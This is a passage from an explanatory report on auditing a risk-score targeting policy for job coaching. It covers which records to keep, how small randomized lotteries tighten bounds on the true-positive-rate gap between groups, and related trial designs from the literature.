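Most of these problems are easier to handle if the agency plans for them before the trial ends, and some of the useful data cost little to collect.

| Keep collecting | What it buys |
|---|---|
| Features that the policy does not use, recorded before each decision | Narrower limits on harm if they predict the outcome, and bounds for later rules that use them |
| The output of every model version for every case, including outputs that nobody saw | Knowledge of where versions agree, so that new participants are needed mainly where they differ |
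| True labels, where they exist | The "correct" branch, which helped to cut the width from 0.70 to 0.33 in the pretrial simulation |
| Who decided each case, in what order, and whether they saw the output | A check on whether effects change with use |
| The share of people treated in each area | A check on whether the trial's bounds still apply as the programme grows |

None of this restores overlap. For that, the office has to leave a few decisions to chance. The table shows what different lotteries would buy with unlimited data:

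| Evidence added to the office's own records | TPR gap without MTR | TPR gap under MTR |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | −1 to 1 | −1 to 1 |
| Withhold coaching from a few random high scorers | −0.80 to 0.88 | −0.80 to 0.88 |
| Coach a few random low scorers | −0.83 to 0.92 | −0.83 to 0.92 |
| Do both | −0.39 to 0.72 | 0.30 |

Either lottery alone provides almost no information about the gap, but the two together are as informative as the original trial and keep the evidence up to date. If the office reversed the policy's decision for a random 10% of each cell, group 1 would lose 0.75 of the 10 jobs per 100 members that the policy adds, and group 2 would lose none. The evidence would accumulate slowly, because a 90/10 lottery needs about 2.8 times as many people as a 50/50 one for the same precision.

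Better designs can reduce the conflict between learning and reaching the people in greatest need. *Learning treatment effects while treating those in need* (Wilder and Welle, 2024) calculates how to balance the two. A programme can often keep 90% of the best achievable targeting and still estimate the average effect with less than twice the sample a full trial would need. An audit of the TPR needs the effect in every cell, so it would require a larger sample.

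*Learning Treatment Effects during Resource Allocation via Priority-Queue Randomization* (Lee, Sundberg and colleagues, 2026) proposes randomly assigning applicants who are waiting for help to priority queues, with odds that depend on their risk score. If the queues do not influence when people apply, treatment is random among applicants with the same score, and standard methods work. Otherwise, the randomization can be used to estimate the effect only for people whose treatment depended on their queue, which would not be enough to estimate a TPR.

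The office may not need to withhold coaching. If it still has the files from before the programme, and the job market has not changed, those files give the success rate of high scorers without coaching. A lottery for a few spare places among low scorers would then give their success rate with coaching, and the office could compute the same bounds as from the trial.
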